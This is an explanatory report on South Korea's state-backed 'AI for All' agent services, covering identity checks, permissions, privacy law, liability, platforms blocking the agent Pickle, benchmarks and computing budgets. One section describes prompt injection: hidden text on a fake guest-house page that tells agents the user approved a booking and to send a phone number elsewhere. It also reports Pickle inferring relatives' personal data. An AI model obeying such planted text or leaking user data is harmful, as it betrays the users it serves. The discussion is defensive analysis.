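SK Telecom plans to use PASS, the mobile carriers' identity-checking service, for certificates. *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year* (Han, 2026) reports that the company promised at the September kickoff to handle the whole procedure for the user, from authentication to payment. It is unclear whether the agent would complete the PASS check itself or only start it and leave the user to complete it on their own phone. If the agent could complete the check, the check would no longer show that the user was present.

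SK Telecom does not appear to have published the results of the review of identity, security and payment risks that 김 reported in October. Kakao has not explained whether opening TokTok Baksa inside KakaoTalk also logs the user in, or how it will check the user's identity before submitting an application.

Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a company may not collect someone's resident registration number, the 13-digit number that identifies every Korean citizen, unless another law specifically allows it. The user's consent is not enough. An operator therefore can't ask for the number in the chat and needs a service such as PASS instead.

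### How OAuth limits an agent

KT plans to add OAuth in the first half of 2027. This standard lets users authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password.

In the Gangneung example, the agent would send the user to the booking site's log-in page. After the user logs in, the site lists the permissions the agent wants, such as viewing past bookings or making new ones. If the user agrees, the site issues an access token, a string of characters that gives the agent only those permissions (unrelated to the tokens of text that a model produces). The agent's software attaches the token to every request, and the site checks that it is still valid and covers the requested action.

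If the key covers only viewing and making bookings, the site will reject a request to change the user's password or saved card. The booking site's software enforces this limit, so it works even when the model misinterprets a request or someone has tricked the model. Keys usually expire, and the user can withdraw one without changing the password.

Pickle, the start-up agent mentioned earlier, instead opens websites in its own cloud browser and uses accounts that the user has connected, according to a ZDNet Korea column from November. A browser logged in as the user can normally do almost anything the user can do on that site, so limits on what the agent does depend much more on its own software.

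OAuth doesn't check whether a particular action is a good idea, so an agent with permission to make bookings can still book the wrong hotel. The permissions are also only as precise as the booking site makes them. If the site offers a single permission for "managing bookings", an agent allowed to book a room is also allowed to cancel one.

안 reported that KT has presented OAuth mainly as a convenience, because a single log-in would cover KT and its partners. But logging in and granting permission are separate steps. If a single log-in also gave the agent full access to every partner account, one mistake could affect all of them. It would be safer for the agent to ask for each permission when it first needs it. KT has not published the permissions it will request or how long they will last.

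SK Telecom and Kakao have said less about outside accounts. MCP, the standard Kakao uses to connect tools, includes optional authorization based on OAuth, but Kakao has not confirmed that TokTok Baksa will require it.

Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the science university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI and found that seven did not know how much of a user's authority they could legally hand to an AI system. Kim presented the results to a privacy commission meeting on 23 September.

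### Which personal data the agent passes on

To book a room, an agent only has to send the hotel a name, a phone number and the dates. The Personal Information Protection Act requires companies to collect only the minimum personal information they need for their purpose, so an agent that sent the hotel the whole conversation, including the user's reason for the trip, would probably break the law.

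The Act does not require fresh consent for every step. A company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it needs the data to carry out a contract or has a legitimate interest (최, 2026, *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표*). Health and biometric data need separate consent, so an agent that passes a user's symptoms to a clinic faces stricter rules than one that passes a phone number to a hotel.

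The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, plans to announce reforms in December that would reduce repeated requests for consent but keep separate consent for sensitive data. In an earlier online discussion held by the commission, 88% of the 1,333 participants said they had seen repeated consent become a formality. Participants probably care more about privacy than most people, but the result fits common experience.

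To limit the data its agent handles, KT has chosen to have it guide users through forms at first instead of filling them in. Lee Kyung-nam of Daum said in October that the service would avoid entering all of a user's identifying information where possible. This reduces the damage from a leak or a wrong entry, but leaves users with the tedious work of completing the forms. Users can still type their address or income into the chat to get better guidance, and KT has not explained whether it will remove such details from saved conversations.

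Saved conversations are a particular concern because KT wants its agent to remember users' interests and habits. In Kim Byoung-pil's survey, six organisations were unsure how long to keep conversation records and long-term memory. Six were also unsure for what purposes they could use information that an AI system had generated or combined.

Combining information can reveal things about people who never consented. Pickle reportedly inferred personal information about users' relatives from linked data. A user booking a family room might reveal their children's ages, and an agent with a memory could link those ages to a school or home address from another conversation.

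The operators may also want to use conversations to train their models. From 9 March 2027, an exception in the Personal Information Protection Act will let companies use personal data to develop AI under certain conditions. The commission's draft decree of 23 November would require them to put someone in charge of the data and to destroy it once they no longer need it. The operators do not appear to have said whether they will use this exception for AI for All.

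### Final confirmation

The most important safeguard for the Gangneung booking is that the agent clearly asks the user before submitting it. SK Telecom has promised that users will check and approve everything its agent does. KT held talks with partners in October about who should authorise the final step, but has not announced the outcome. Partners have a say because a booking site may require its own confirmation page. Kakao published principles for agents in October that call for human oversight and emergency controls, but it has not listed the actions that will need approval.

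Kim Byoung-pil found that organisations generally had a person approve payments, changes to personal data, transfers of data outside the organisation and changes to permissions. Kim Myung-joo, who heads the government's AI Safety Institute, told ZDNet Korea in November that developers should separate easily fixed mistakes from actions that are hard to reverse. He wants a person to approve any action that spends money or deletes important files.

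By this test, the agent could search for rooms without approval, and perhaps hold one the user can cancel for free, but it would need approval to book a non-refundable room. This is less strict than SK Telecom's promise but would interrupt the user less often. People who approve ten trivial steps a day may stop reading the requests and approve a 240,000 won charge without noticing it.

When the agent asks the user to approve a hotel booking, it should show the hotel, dates, number of guests, total price and cancellation terms. The software should take these details from the booking site rather than from the model's summary. Otherwise, if the model mixes up two hotels, it could show the user the right name and book the wrong one. The approval should apply only to the details shown. If the price rises from 230,000 to 260,000 won before the agent submits the booking, the agent should ask again.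 On SK Telecom's phone line, the agent would have to read all of this aloud, and callers may miss a detail they would notice on a screen.

### Payment approval

To pay for the room safely, the agent could prepare the payment and open the card company's own screen, where the user enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint. The agent then never needs the card number, and the user sees the amount a second time.

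Alternatively, the user could give the agent standing permission to pay up to a limit. This is more convenient, especially by phone, but the user would need a daily or monthly limit as well as a limit on each payment. With only a 50,000 won limit on each payment, ten mistaken payments could cost 500,000 won.

The operators have not said which method they will use, who will store card details or whether users can set a limit. All three groups include a card company or a bank, which should make a secure connection easier.

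Korea's Electronic Financial Transactions Act covers the cards, passwords, certificates and biometric data that people use to order a payment or prove who they are. Financial companies must manage these carefully and check a customer's identity before issuing them. The Act long predates AI agents that can shop, so it is less clear how it would apply to a standing permission that a user gives an agent. It is also still unsettled who pays for an unauthorised purchase.

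### Records and cancellation

If the agent books the wrong weekend, the user needs to know whether the request was unclear or the agent misread it. Kim Myung-joo wants agents to keep logs of the instructions they receive and the actions they take. For the Gangneung booking, a useful log would also include the confirmation the user saw and the hotel's reply.

The science ministry told the lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom, in a written answer that became public on 6 November, that it would discuss with the operators how users could view or obtain the usage records they need to prove harm. Kim wants a legal right to these records rather than a recommendation. Financial News argued in November that users should also be able to see which permissions they gave and how the agent used their government data. Kakao's software is supposed to track each task and its result, which could provide much of this information,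 but Kakao has not promised to show it to users.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk because they record a person's trips, purchases and applications in one place. The operators have not announced how long they will keep the logs.

Withdrawing the OAuth permission stops an agent from making new bookings but does not cancel existing ones. A hotel booking must be cancelled separately, ideally before the hotel starts charging a fee. Korean law generally lets people withdraw from an online purchase within seven days, but there are exceptions, and a room booked for the coming weekend can lose its value well before then. The operators have not described how their agents would cancel a booking or warn users about a deadline.

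### Rules in force and rules still in preparation

Korea already has general laws on privacy, AI and payment, but the rules written specifically for agents are mostly drafts.

| Rule or guidance | Date and status on 6 December 2026 | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Companies must tell people that they are using AI, and high-impact systems have further duties |
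| Amended Personal Information Protection Act | In force since 11 September 2026 | Fines for repeated or serious violations can reach 10% of revenue |
| Privacy commission's guide to agents | Due at the end of 2026 | It should explain how existing privacy law applies to agents |
| Privacy exception for AI development | Starts on 9 March 2027 | Companies may use personal data to develop AI under set conditions |
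| User-protection guide for agents | Draft presented on 12 November; unlikely to be ready in 2026 | Companies would explain permissions, approval points, records and ways to stop the agent |
| AI user-protection law | Outline presented on 30 November | Agents would have to stay within their authority, ask before important actions, keep records and stop on request |
| Amendment to the AI Basic Act | Under consideration in November | The law would define agents and set rules for them |

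The new privacy fines, which 김 reported in July, give large companies such as SK Telecom and Kakao a strong reason to be careful, although the 10% maximum applies only to repeated or serious violations.

The AI Basic Act's extra safety and risk-management duties may not apply to many of these services. Haggard (2026) explains in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that the Act places extra safety duties on systems above a set level of computing power and requires risk management in ten "high-impact" areas, including healthcare and public services. The computing threshold is very high, and the Korean models in AI for All are probably below it. Booking a hotel is not a high-impact use, and helping with a benefit application may not be either. The public-services category mainly covers decisions that government bodies make, such as whether someone qualifies, and an agent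 that only explains a scheme and sends the form doesn't make those decisions.

That gap helps explain why the government is considering an amendment, which ZDNet Korea reported on 25 November. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a public research institute, is writing the user-protection guide, and outsiders were still reviewing its draft in November. Kwon Eun-jung, a law professor at Gachon University, leads the research group behind the proposed user-protection law. She suggested at an event that the law set out users' rights and companies' minimum duties, and that an industry code cover the technical details. Industry representatives there worried about overlapping rules.

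The launch will therefore come before most of these rules. The privacy commission's guide is the most likely to be published around the same time, but the operators will have had little chance to design their services around it.

### Text that misleads an agent

An agent reads web pages, messages and tool results. Its language model receives all of this as text, along with the user's request, and may mistake something it reads for an instruction. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this mistake.

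For example, the owner of a fake guest house could use white letters on a white background to tell AI agents that the user has already approved the room and wants their phone number sent to a certain address. A person looking at the page wouldn't notice the message, but the agent might obey it.

This problem could arise in a different place in each service. KT's agent may read posts that members of the public wrote in Daum's online communities. SK Telecom's agent could receive misleading instructions in a text message or from someone it phones. Kakao's agent may rely on results from tools that outside developers run.

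Companies can filter for suspicious text, but filters work by probability, and an attacker can reword the text until it gets through. Yoo Sang-yoon, who runs the security company AIM Intelligence, warned in September against relying on such guardrails alone and said the focus was moving to controlling permissions and actions. He sells security products, but his argument is sound, because even a filter that stops 99% of attacks would let through about 100 of 10,000.

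Limits enforced outside the model give better protection. Kim Byoung-pil's survey included designs in which a separate system decides whether an agent may read personal data or send it elsewhere. In the guest-house example, this system could let the agent send the phone number only to the booking site the user chose. The model might still follow the hidden sentence, but the system would block the resulting request.

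A sandbox, an isolated space in which the agent opens pages, keeps a harmful page away from other systems. Kim Myung-joo recommends using a second AI system to watch for unusual actions. Korean IT services companies are combining limited permissions with human approval for important tasks and records for later audits, according to 강 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 '월권' 막아라…IT서비스사, 통제체계 구축 속도*. None of these safeguards would necessarily stop the agent from recommending the fake guest house. The user would have to notice something odd before approving the booking, or the booking site would have to remove the listing.

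The operators have not published tests of how well their agents resist such attacks. 김 reports in *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발* that KISA, the government's internet security agency, began work in September on a security guide that covers autonomous agents.

### How Kakao plans to vet outside agents

Kakao's marketplace adds another risk because users would give their data to agents that Kakao did not write. 김 reported in October that Kakao was building a system to check that outside agents do not harm users or access personal data without permission.

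Kakao's agent principles give some idea of what it may check. They divide the risks into five areas: who is in control, the agent's goals, its permissions, the information it relies on and its interactions with others. Financial News reported that Kakao has turned the principles into a three-stage checklist, in which staff describe the service, identify its risks and decide whether the controls are good enough. Kakao planned to start using it by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether TokTok Baksa will go through this review before it launches or whether the checklist will apply to outside developers.

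Kakao would need to check agents after updates as well as before they enter the marketplace, because many outside tools run on the developer's own servers and a developer could change the software after passing the first check. It would also need to monitor what data agents request and be able to remove an agent quickly. Kakao has not published its criteria or said whether it will take these steps.

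NIPA also wants to open AI for All to more outside agent companies, but only once privacy and security arrangements are in place. The marketplace may not open on 15 December, so Kakao may have more time to finish its vetting system than its launch date suggests.

### Official reviews before launch

The science ministry planned a private inspection of the three beta services on 16 October. 김 reported that it was meant to check on development. In September, the ministry had said the closed beta would focus on safety tests, according to 안's transcript of the kickoff. The ministry does not appear to have published findings from the inspection or the tests. 김 reported that the operators were making their own final checks on 2 December.

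The AI Safety Institute has tested models from the government's independent foundation model project. Given the programme's rule on Korean models, these may include some that people will use in AI for All. The tests would then be useful but indirect evidence about the agents. Kim Myung-joo said that a model's answers to fixed questions do not show how an agent will behave, and that testers need to watch the agent use tools in a simulated environment.

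The institute also took part in an assessment at Kakao before the company used an AI system, which Kim did not name. He appears to be one of the seven outside advisers who helped Kakao write its agent principles. Neither fact shows that the institute examined TokTok Baksa. The institute has no power to approve or stop a launch, and Kim said companies do not necessarily give it access when it wants to run tests.

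The privacy commission offers a voluntary review for companies developing a new service. The company and the commission agree on how the service will comply with the law, and the commission does not penalise the company if it keeps to the agreement. By May the commission had completed 20 such reviews, ZDNet Korea reported. Between March and November it checked six services that had since launched, including SK Telecom's virtual phone numbers for public surveys, and found that all six complied with their agreements. One company also cut the time it kept important personal data by more than 75%.

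AI for All was not among the six, but its operators may still have asked for a review, because the follow-up checks cover only services already in use. Their tight schedule may have discouraged them, though. Some companies told the commission that a review could delay a launch if it required major changes.

It is unclear whether the National Intelligence Service, which advised on the AI National Secretary pilot, has examined the three new services. Such a review would matter most before the agents start submitting applications to government systems, because an attacker who took control of an agent could then reach official records as well as hotel bookings.

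## Mistaken actions, liability and companies that block agents

A company can refuse to deal with an agent even when the user has approved the action. Several Korean companies began doing so in November 2026 because of Pickle, a start-up's agent that logs in to websites and makes phone calls for its users.

A six-person Silicon Valley company released a beta of the AI agent Pickle in Korea on 14 October. By early December it had drawn about 700,000 users in total, according to the company's chief executive, Park Chae-geun (Moon, 2026, *Why Koreans love viral AI agent Pickle*). Phone calls are a large part of its appeal. When The Korea Herald tried it, Pickle rang a restaurant in central Seoul and asked an employee about free tables and break times. SK Telecom wants its own agent to make similar calls. Pickle always introduces itself as an AI assistant on calls, and users cannot turn this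 off. Reviewers were enthusiastic about handing over tedious calls, though some reported glitches and invented answers.

### What Korail, Kakao and others did

Korail, the state-owned railway operator, blocked Pickle from its ticketing system in November. It said automated booking reduced ordinary customers' chances of getting a ticket and could strain the system, as 유 reported on 28 November. High-speed KTX trains often sell out, and people had been using Pickle to get seats on full trains. An agent can presumably do this by repeatedly checking for cancellations. If 10,000 agents each checked every ten seconds, Korail would receive 1,000 requests a second, and someone checking by hand would rarely reach a free seat first.

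Pickle introduced a function that read and answered users' KakaoTalk messages, then stopped it within a day, Seoul Shinmun reported on 12 November. Kakao said it would look into whether Pickle's link to KakaoTalk broke its policies or the law. 서 reported on 6 December that Kakao had not itself cut Pickle off, although some accounts describe this as a block.

The dispute also appears to have reached customer service at the National Health Insurance Service. It is unconfirmed whether the Service formally refuses calls from agents or, if so, since when.

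Other companies have announced clearer restrictions. The table combines reports from *이통3사·네이버, AI 에이전트 고객센터 대리 상담 제한* (정, 2026), *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea* (IANS) and *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping* (Nam, 2026).

| Company | Date | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus | Reported on 23 November | They limit customer-service calls from agents | Staff cannot verify the agent's authority, and its legal status is unclear |
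| Naver | Calls by 23 November, log-ins from the night of 1 December | It limits customer-service calls from agents and stops Pickle from logging in for users | Service stability and user protection |
| Musinsa (fashion shop) | Notice reported on 4 December | It bars automated systems from using the site, writing reviews or contacting customer service | Protecting account information and keeping reviews genuine |
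| Coupang (online shop) | 4 December | Agents need its written approval or must use a method it permits | Automated tools may disrupt the service for others |

The phone companies may answer an agent's general questions if no identity check is needed, 안 reported. For anything else, they call the account holder and deal with that person directly.

On 4 December the science ministry brought AI companies, platforms and phone companies together to discuss the conflict. Park told reporters afterwards that Pickle had heard about many of the platforms' difficulties and that its top priority was a safe, stable service. He was conciliatory but did not commit Pickle to stop using customers' own log-ins.

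### Why a company may refuse

The phone companies have good reason to worry about identity. For some tasks, they accept a letter of authority and an identity card from someone acting for a relative. An agent has no equivalent document. Even if it gives the customer's name and date of birth, staff cannot tell whether the customer asked it to cancel the contract or only to check the bill. Reading the bill to the wrong caller would also leak personal data.

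Agents can also slow the service for everyone else. According to 안, some repeat the same question or keep asking unnecessary ones while other customers wait.

Naver and Coupang also have commercial reasons to block agents. Naver earns much of its revenue from search advertising, and a shopper who sees only the agent's shortlist doesn't see the adverts. Both companies also learn from what people search for, click on and leave in the basket, and an agent doesn't produce the same record. Industry officials told Nam that smaller shops have less to lose from agents. Gmarket works with agents because they may bring customers who would otherwise start on Naver or Coupang. SSG.com accepts orders from agents but not calls to customer service.

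Security therefore doesn't seem to be Naver's only reason for blocking agents. Naver has blocked Pickle's log-ins, but its users can still buy things through Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. However, Naver may have judged Dots to be safer, since it says it will assess agents on security and reliability.

### The case for choosing one's own representative

Companies that refuse calls from agents can shut out the people who need agents most. Edaily reported on 30 November that Pickle had become the "eyes and ears" of some disabled users, who now face the same restrictions as everyone else. The phone companies' practice of ringing the account holder works badly for someone who asked an agent to call because they are deaf. It could also frustrate older people who find automated phone menus hard to follow.

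A company that lets relatives act for customers could reasonably let agents do so too, provided it can check the agent's authority. It could still restrict how agents use its services. Korail could limit how often each customer's agent checks for seats, so that agents don't overload its ticketing system, and a call centre could end a call that keeps repeating itself.

Companies lack a common way to check what a user has authorised. OAuth permissions could provide one on websites, but call centres would need a phone equivalent, such as a code the customer approves in the company's app. Such a standard would address the concern about identity but would not restore lost advertising. If Naver and Coupang still refused agents that met it, the commercial explanation for blocking them would look much stronger.

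### Do the government-backed agents face the same refusals?

The AI for All agents will have a means of booking train tickets that Pickle lacks. Nam (2026) reported in *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns* that Korail, the science ministry and the three operators signed an agreement on 2 December under which Korail will open its reservation, payment and ticketing APIs. A user could ask for two seats from Seoul to Busan tomorrow morning, and the agent would find and book them. This is unlikely to work on 15 December, because 최 and 윤 reported a week before the signing that the government planned to add a KTX booking agent from 2027.

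Elsewhere, an agreement with the company seems to matter more than official status. Musinsa generally bars automated systems, but it belongs to KT's group and has agreed to work with OpenAI. Coupang is not among the operators' main partners and has announced no exception for AI for All in its new terms. KT's agent could still compare products from shops that cooperate, but it would need Coupang's approval to order from Coupang.

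Partnerships help SK Telecom less, because its agent is meant to phone businesses that have no connection with the group. Even a call from the user's own number does not prove what the user authorised. SK Telecom wants restaurants and public offices to take calls from its agent, but its own customer service limits calls from AI agents. The other two groups each include a phone company with the same policy, and none of the three companies appears to have said whether it will make an exception for AI for All.

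Public offices may also become wary of agents. Edaily's *"챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026) described people using AI assistants to make repeated complaint calls to officials. A government-backed agent that did the same would be just as disruptive, so its operators would need to limit repeat calls themselves.

### Does this favour the chosen operators?

A start-up official quoted by Nam asked whether young companies would have the same chance to use Korail's official APIs. The official argued that start-ups have less room to innovate if what an agent can do depends on business agreements. Foreign companies could also call the arrangement a trade barrier. Pickle's company is based in the United States, and OpenAI's agents cannot book KTX tickets either.

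Korail replied that it restricts a method rather than particular companies. It objects to agents that use a customer's account to operate its website or app without Korail's approval, and says the same rule applies to Korean and foreign services. It says an official API meets security and privacy standards and makes clear who is responsible.

This is a good defence of using APIs, but it doesn't explain why only three groups have access to them. The operators won an open competition to build a free public service, but the ministry was not choosing who could sell train tickets. Korail's argument about fairness to passengers is also incomplete. An AI for All agent could take a scarce seat before a person does, just as Pickle could, unless Korail limits repeated searches through the API. It has not announced such a limit.

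The plan to open AI for All to outside agent companies could answer part of the objection. But a start-up that joined would reach Korail through a programme run with its larger competitors, on terms that are still unknown. It would be fairer for Korail to publish its security requirements and let any company that meets them apply for the API. Korail is a public company that controls most of the country's rail tickets, so it has a stronger duty to do this than a private shop.

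### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

Suppose a user asks for two train tickets for Friday and the agent spends 120,000 won on tickets for Saturday. The user may be able to cancel for a fee, which someone has to pay. If nobody notices the mistake until the train has left, the whole 120,000 won may be lost.

Korea's Civil Act has rules for people who act on behalf of others. A contract that a representative makes for a customer binds the customer if the representative acted within their authority. If the representative exceeded their authority, the contract generally does not bind the customer unless the customer later accepts it or the seller had good reason to believe the representative had that authority. The seller can sometimes claim against the representative instead. These rules fit AI agents badly because software is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone money.

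The Framework Act on Electronic Documents and Transactions is closer to this case because it treats a message that a program sends automatically for someone as that person's own. Korail could therefore argue that the Saturday order came from the user. The user might answer that the operator set up and controlled the program. Korean law also lets people cancel a contract they made because of an important mistake, unless they were grossly negligent. Someone who approved a screen that clearly showed Saturday would have weak grounds for cancelling.

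The E-Commerce Act requires sellers to let customers check and correct an order before they pay. When an agent orders through an API, the customer may never see the seller's page, so the seller and the operator need to agree on who shows the order details. The Act also requires companies that only connect buyers with sellers to tell customers that they are not the seller. If they don't, they can share liability for losses the seller causes. This rule could matter for KT's shopping service, but it covers a seller's faults rather than an agent's misunderstanding.

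Payment law may protect users less than they expect. Under the Electronic Financial Transactions Act, financial companies generally cover losses from forged credentials, hacking and processing failures. If the card company correctly charged 120,000 won for the Saturday tickets, the payment did not fail. A financial company can also pass losses to a customer who was grossly negligent, and the rules under the Act list letting someone else use a payment credential as an example of gross negligence. It is unclear whether giving a card password to an AI service would count. Approving the payment on the card company's own screen would avoid this problem.

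The user's remaining option is a claim against the operator whose agent misread the request. The operators do not appear to have published terms on what they will pay for. Korean law on standard contracts prevents them from excluding liability for deliberate or grossly negligent harm, but misreading a date may be neither. The user might have to show that the operator was careless, for instance because its software never checked the ticket's date against the request.

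The table applies these general rules to the train tickets. It is a rough guide because the rules predate this kind of agent and a court could read them differently.

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user named the wrong day | The user | The agent ignored an obvious contradiction in the request |
| The agent chose the wrong day and never showed the details | The user may have to pay Korail first, then claim from the operator | The operator's terms may limit the claim |
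| The agent chose the wrong day and the user approved it | The user, perhaps with a share for the operator | The screen or voice message may have been unclear |
| The agent sent the right day but Korail recorded another | Korail | The records may not show where the error arose |
| The card company charged twice for one order | The card company | The agent may have sent the order twice |
| A hidden instruction tricked the agent into buying | Unsettled between the user, the operator and the payment company | The purchase may or may not count as unauthorised |

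Few people would go to court over 120,000 won, so a quick refund procedure would help users more than a strong legal claim. The operator is best placed to run the procedure because it holds the agent's records. It could refund the user, then recover the money from Korail or a partner if they were at fault. Some users would blame the agent after changing their minds, so the operator would have to check the original request before paying.

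The government has not settled these questions. According to 안, the phone companies said current law gives no single rule for who is responsible if an AI changes a phone plan or cancels a service against the user's wishes. The proposed amendment to the AI Basic Act may address both the authority users give an agent and responsibility for what it does. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon acknowledged in late November that there had been little policy discussion of tasks that agents perform for users. On 24 November, the internet security agency, KISA, advised minimal permissions and human approval of important tasks. Following this advice should prevent some mistakes, but it does not establish who is liable for those that still happen.

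Korail's agreement could settle the question sooner for train tickets. Korail says access through its API clearly defines responsibility, but neither Korail nor the operators appear to have published how they would divide the cost of a mistake.

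## Test results, model quality and computing capacity

Neither the operators nor the science ministry appears to have published a task success rate, the share of requests that an agent completes correctly. People outside the programme therefore cannot yet tell how often the agents will make mistakes like the one with the Saturday train tickets.

### What the closed beta tested

The closed beta started with functions that can do little damage. SK Telecom and Kakao planned to begin with basic chatbots and KT with Ieum Inside, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*. Bookings and applications were to follow in stages, so the early weeks probably produced little evidence about actions the agents take for users.

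The operators have not released the test questions, the list of tasks or the number of testers. 송 reported on 1 December that the testers were still people connected with the service. If the operators widened the test in November, they did not open it to the general public.

Government checks have produced no public results either. In September the ministry planned to have the privacy commission, the internet security agency KISA and the AI Safety Institute verify the services' security before the beta opened, as Han and Shin (2026) reported in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*. The ministry scheduled its own inspection for 16 October, the day the beta began, so inspectors could review the progress of development but not testers' findings. ZDNet Korea reported that by December the ministry was also running a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its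 weaknesses.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, made the most direct public comment on quality. He told reporters on 25 November that he had tried the service, found it better than he had expected and thought it could compete with American services to some extent, 안 reported.

### The 90% statement

Six days later, Bae told the cabinet that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI. According to ZDNet Korea, he said 90% or more, and added that the original aim had been only to match the free foreign versions. None of the published accounts names the foreign models, the tests or who ran them. It is also unclear whether the figure covers all three services and whether it measures completed tasks or only answers.

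The results depend heavily on the choice of test. Researchers at Seoul National University gave Korean and foreign models 9,396 questions in Korean, and foreign models came first in all seven areas (서, 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). The last column below shows the best Korean score divided by the best foreign score.

| Area | Best Korean model | Best foreign model | Korean score as a share of the foreign score |
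|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Kanana 2 (Kakao), 95.4 | Claude Opus 4.7, 99.1 | 96% |
| Hard science | Kanana 2, 88.5 | GPT-5.5, 97.8 | 91% |
| Following instructions | Kanana 2, 76.6 | Gemma 4 (Google), 85.0 | 90% |
| Understanding literature | Mi:dm 2.0 (KT), 86.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, 98.8 | 88% |
| Mathematics | A.X 4.0 Light (SK Telecom), 82.2 | GPT-5.5, 96.3 | 85% |
| Understanding emotions | EXAONE 4.0 (LG), 61.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, 79.2 | 77% |
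| Common sense and context | EXAONE 4.0, 69.8 | Claude Opus 4.7, 93.4 | 75% |

Korean models reached 90% in only three of the seven areas, and Kanana 2 had the best Korean score in all three. In hard science, Kanana 2 got 91% of GPT-5.5's score but made about five times as many mistakes (11.5% of questions against 2.2%). For an agent that spends money, the number of mistakes is more useful than the relative score.

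These results are a weak guide to the December services. AI for All uses newer Korean models, such as K-EXAONE 2.0 instead of EXAONE 4.0, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with the GPT-6 series. The researchers also tested only answers, so a model that did well on every question could still book the wrong day.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests into one index. The tests include realistic work tasks and the use of tools to handle banking requests, which is closer to an agent's job. 서 reported August scores for some of the newer models: 47 for Motif 3, 37 for Upstage's Solar Open 2, 35 for SK Telecom's A.X-K2 and 31 for K-EXAONE 2.0.

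The spread makes a single figure of 90% hard to interpret. If Motif 3 were at 90% of a paid foreign model's score on this index, K-EXAONE 2.0 would be at only about 59%. The developers may have improved their models since August, and a service with good search and partner data can do better than its model alone. But Kakao's group, which relies on EXAONE and Kanana, would need a large improvement to reach 90%.

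The ministry had commissioned the August scores for its independent foundation model project, where benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. Motif came top of the index but was eliminated. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung explained that its model had rated lower than the others on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*.

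### How much computing each user gets

Unlimited free use requires enough processors to meet peak demand, and someone has to pay for them all year. The government allocated 512 of Nvidia's B200 AI processors for 2026. Kim and Han reported that in July it planned to give 256 to the top-ranked bidder and 128 to each of the other two. It does not appear to have published the final split.

The 2027 budget is 250 billion won. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, broke it down at the September kickoff, according to Han and Shin. About 170 billion won would go to leasing roughly 2,000 B200s. Another 30 billion would go to the operators, 10 billion each, for running their systems and working with partners. The remaining 50 billion would help connect agents from outside developers to the three platforms.

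Each operator is aiming for 5 million monthly active users by the end of 2026, or 15 million in total, although someone who uses all three services counts three times. If the operators hit their targets, there will be one processor for about 29,000 monthly users, or roughly three seconds of processor time per user per day. With 2,000 processors, each user would get about 11.5 seconds per day.

Three seconds is enough for more answers than it seems, because one processor answers many people at once. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) cites an Nvidia test in which a B200 produced about 10,000 output tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters. Nam assumed that each user asks four questions a day, that each answer takes 500 tokens, and that peak demand is six times the average.

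The same assumptions work for one operator with 5 million monthly users. Suppose 2 million of them use the service on a given day:

- 2 million users × 2,000 tokens = 4 billion tokens a day
- 4 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 46,000 tokens a second on average
- 46,000 × 6 = about 278,000 tokens a second at the peak
- 278,000 ÷ 10,000 = about 28 processors

An equal share would give each operator about 171 processors in 2026 and 667 in 2027, easily enough for simple chat. The table changes two assumptions, since a larger model might run ten times slower and agents might use five times as many tokens because they work in several steps. Both multiples are illustrations, not measurements.

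| Processors one operator needs at the peak | Chat: 2,000 tokens per user a day | Agent tasks: 10,000 tokens per user a day |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized model, 10,000 tokens a second | 28 | 139 |
| Large model, 1,000 tokens a second | 278 | 1,389 |

Running a large model for every chat would exceed the 2026 share but fit within the 2027 one. Running it for agent tasks would need twice the 2027 share. The real figure should fall in between, since operators can send easy questions to light models and add their own processors. But the calculation leaves out speech recognition and reading long documents, and Nvidia's test was probably run under better conditions than a public service will have.

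Kim Kyung-man said 2,000 B200s comfortably exceed what Korean chatbots currently need. That is plausible for chat, but the programme is meant to get people using agents and to reach many more users. 안 reported that SK Telecom is aiming for about 10 million monthly users in 2027 and that KT is preparing its system to handle up to 20 million.

### The argument over cost

In July, before the ministry had chosen the operators, an official at an AI company told Nam that the timetable looked feasible but that it was unclear who would pay for the tokens. Nam added that costs could rise because conversations may get longer, people who now pay for AI could bring their heaviest work to a free service, and agents cost more to run. An operator could reduce the cost of free unlimited use with smaller models, but these may struggle with complex questions and public services.

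Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper, questioned the business model. Internet companies turned user data into advertising revenue, but conversations with an AI do not automatically earn enough to cover computing costs. Kim also pointed out that nobody had publicly verified the programme's performance, and that people would blame the government if companies began to limit free use. Kim suggested helping citizens access AI tools already on the market instead.

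The government also plans to spend about 20 billion won on shared subscriptions from March 2027 so that university students can use paid AI at no personal cost, according to *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입* (안, 2026). The plan suggests that the government doesn't expect AI for All to replace paid services for everyone.

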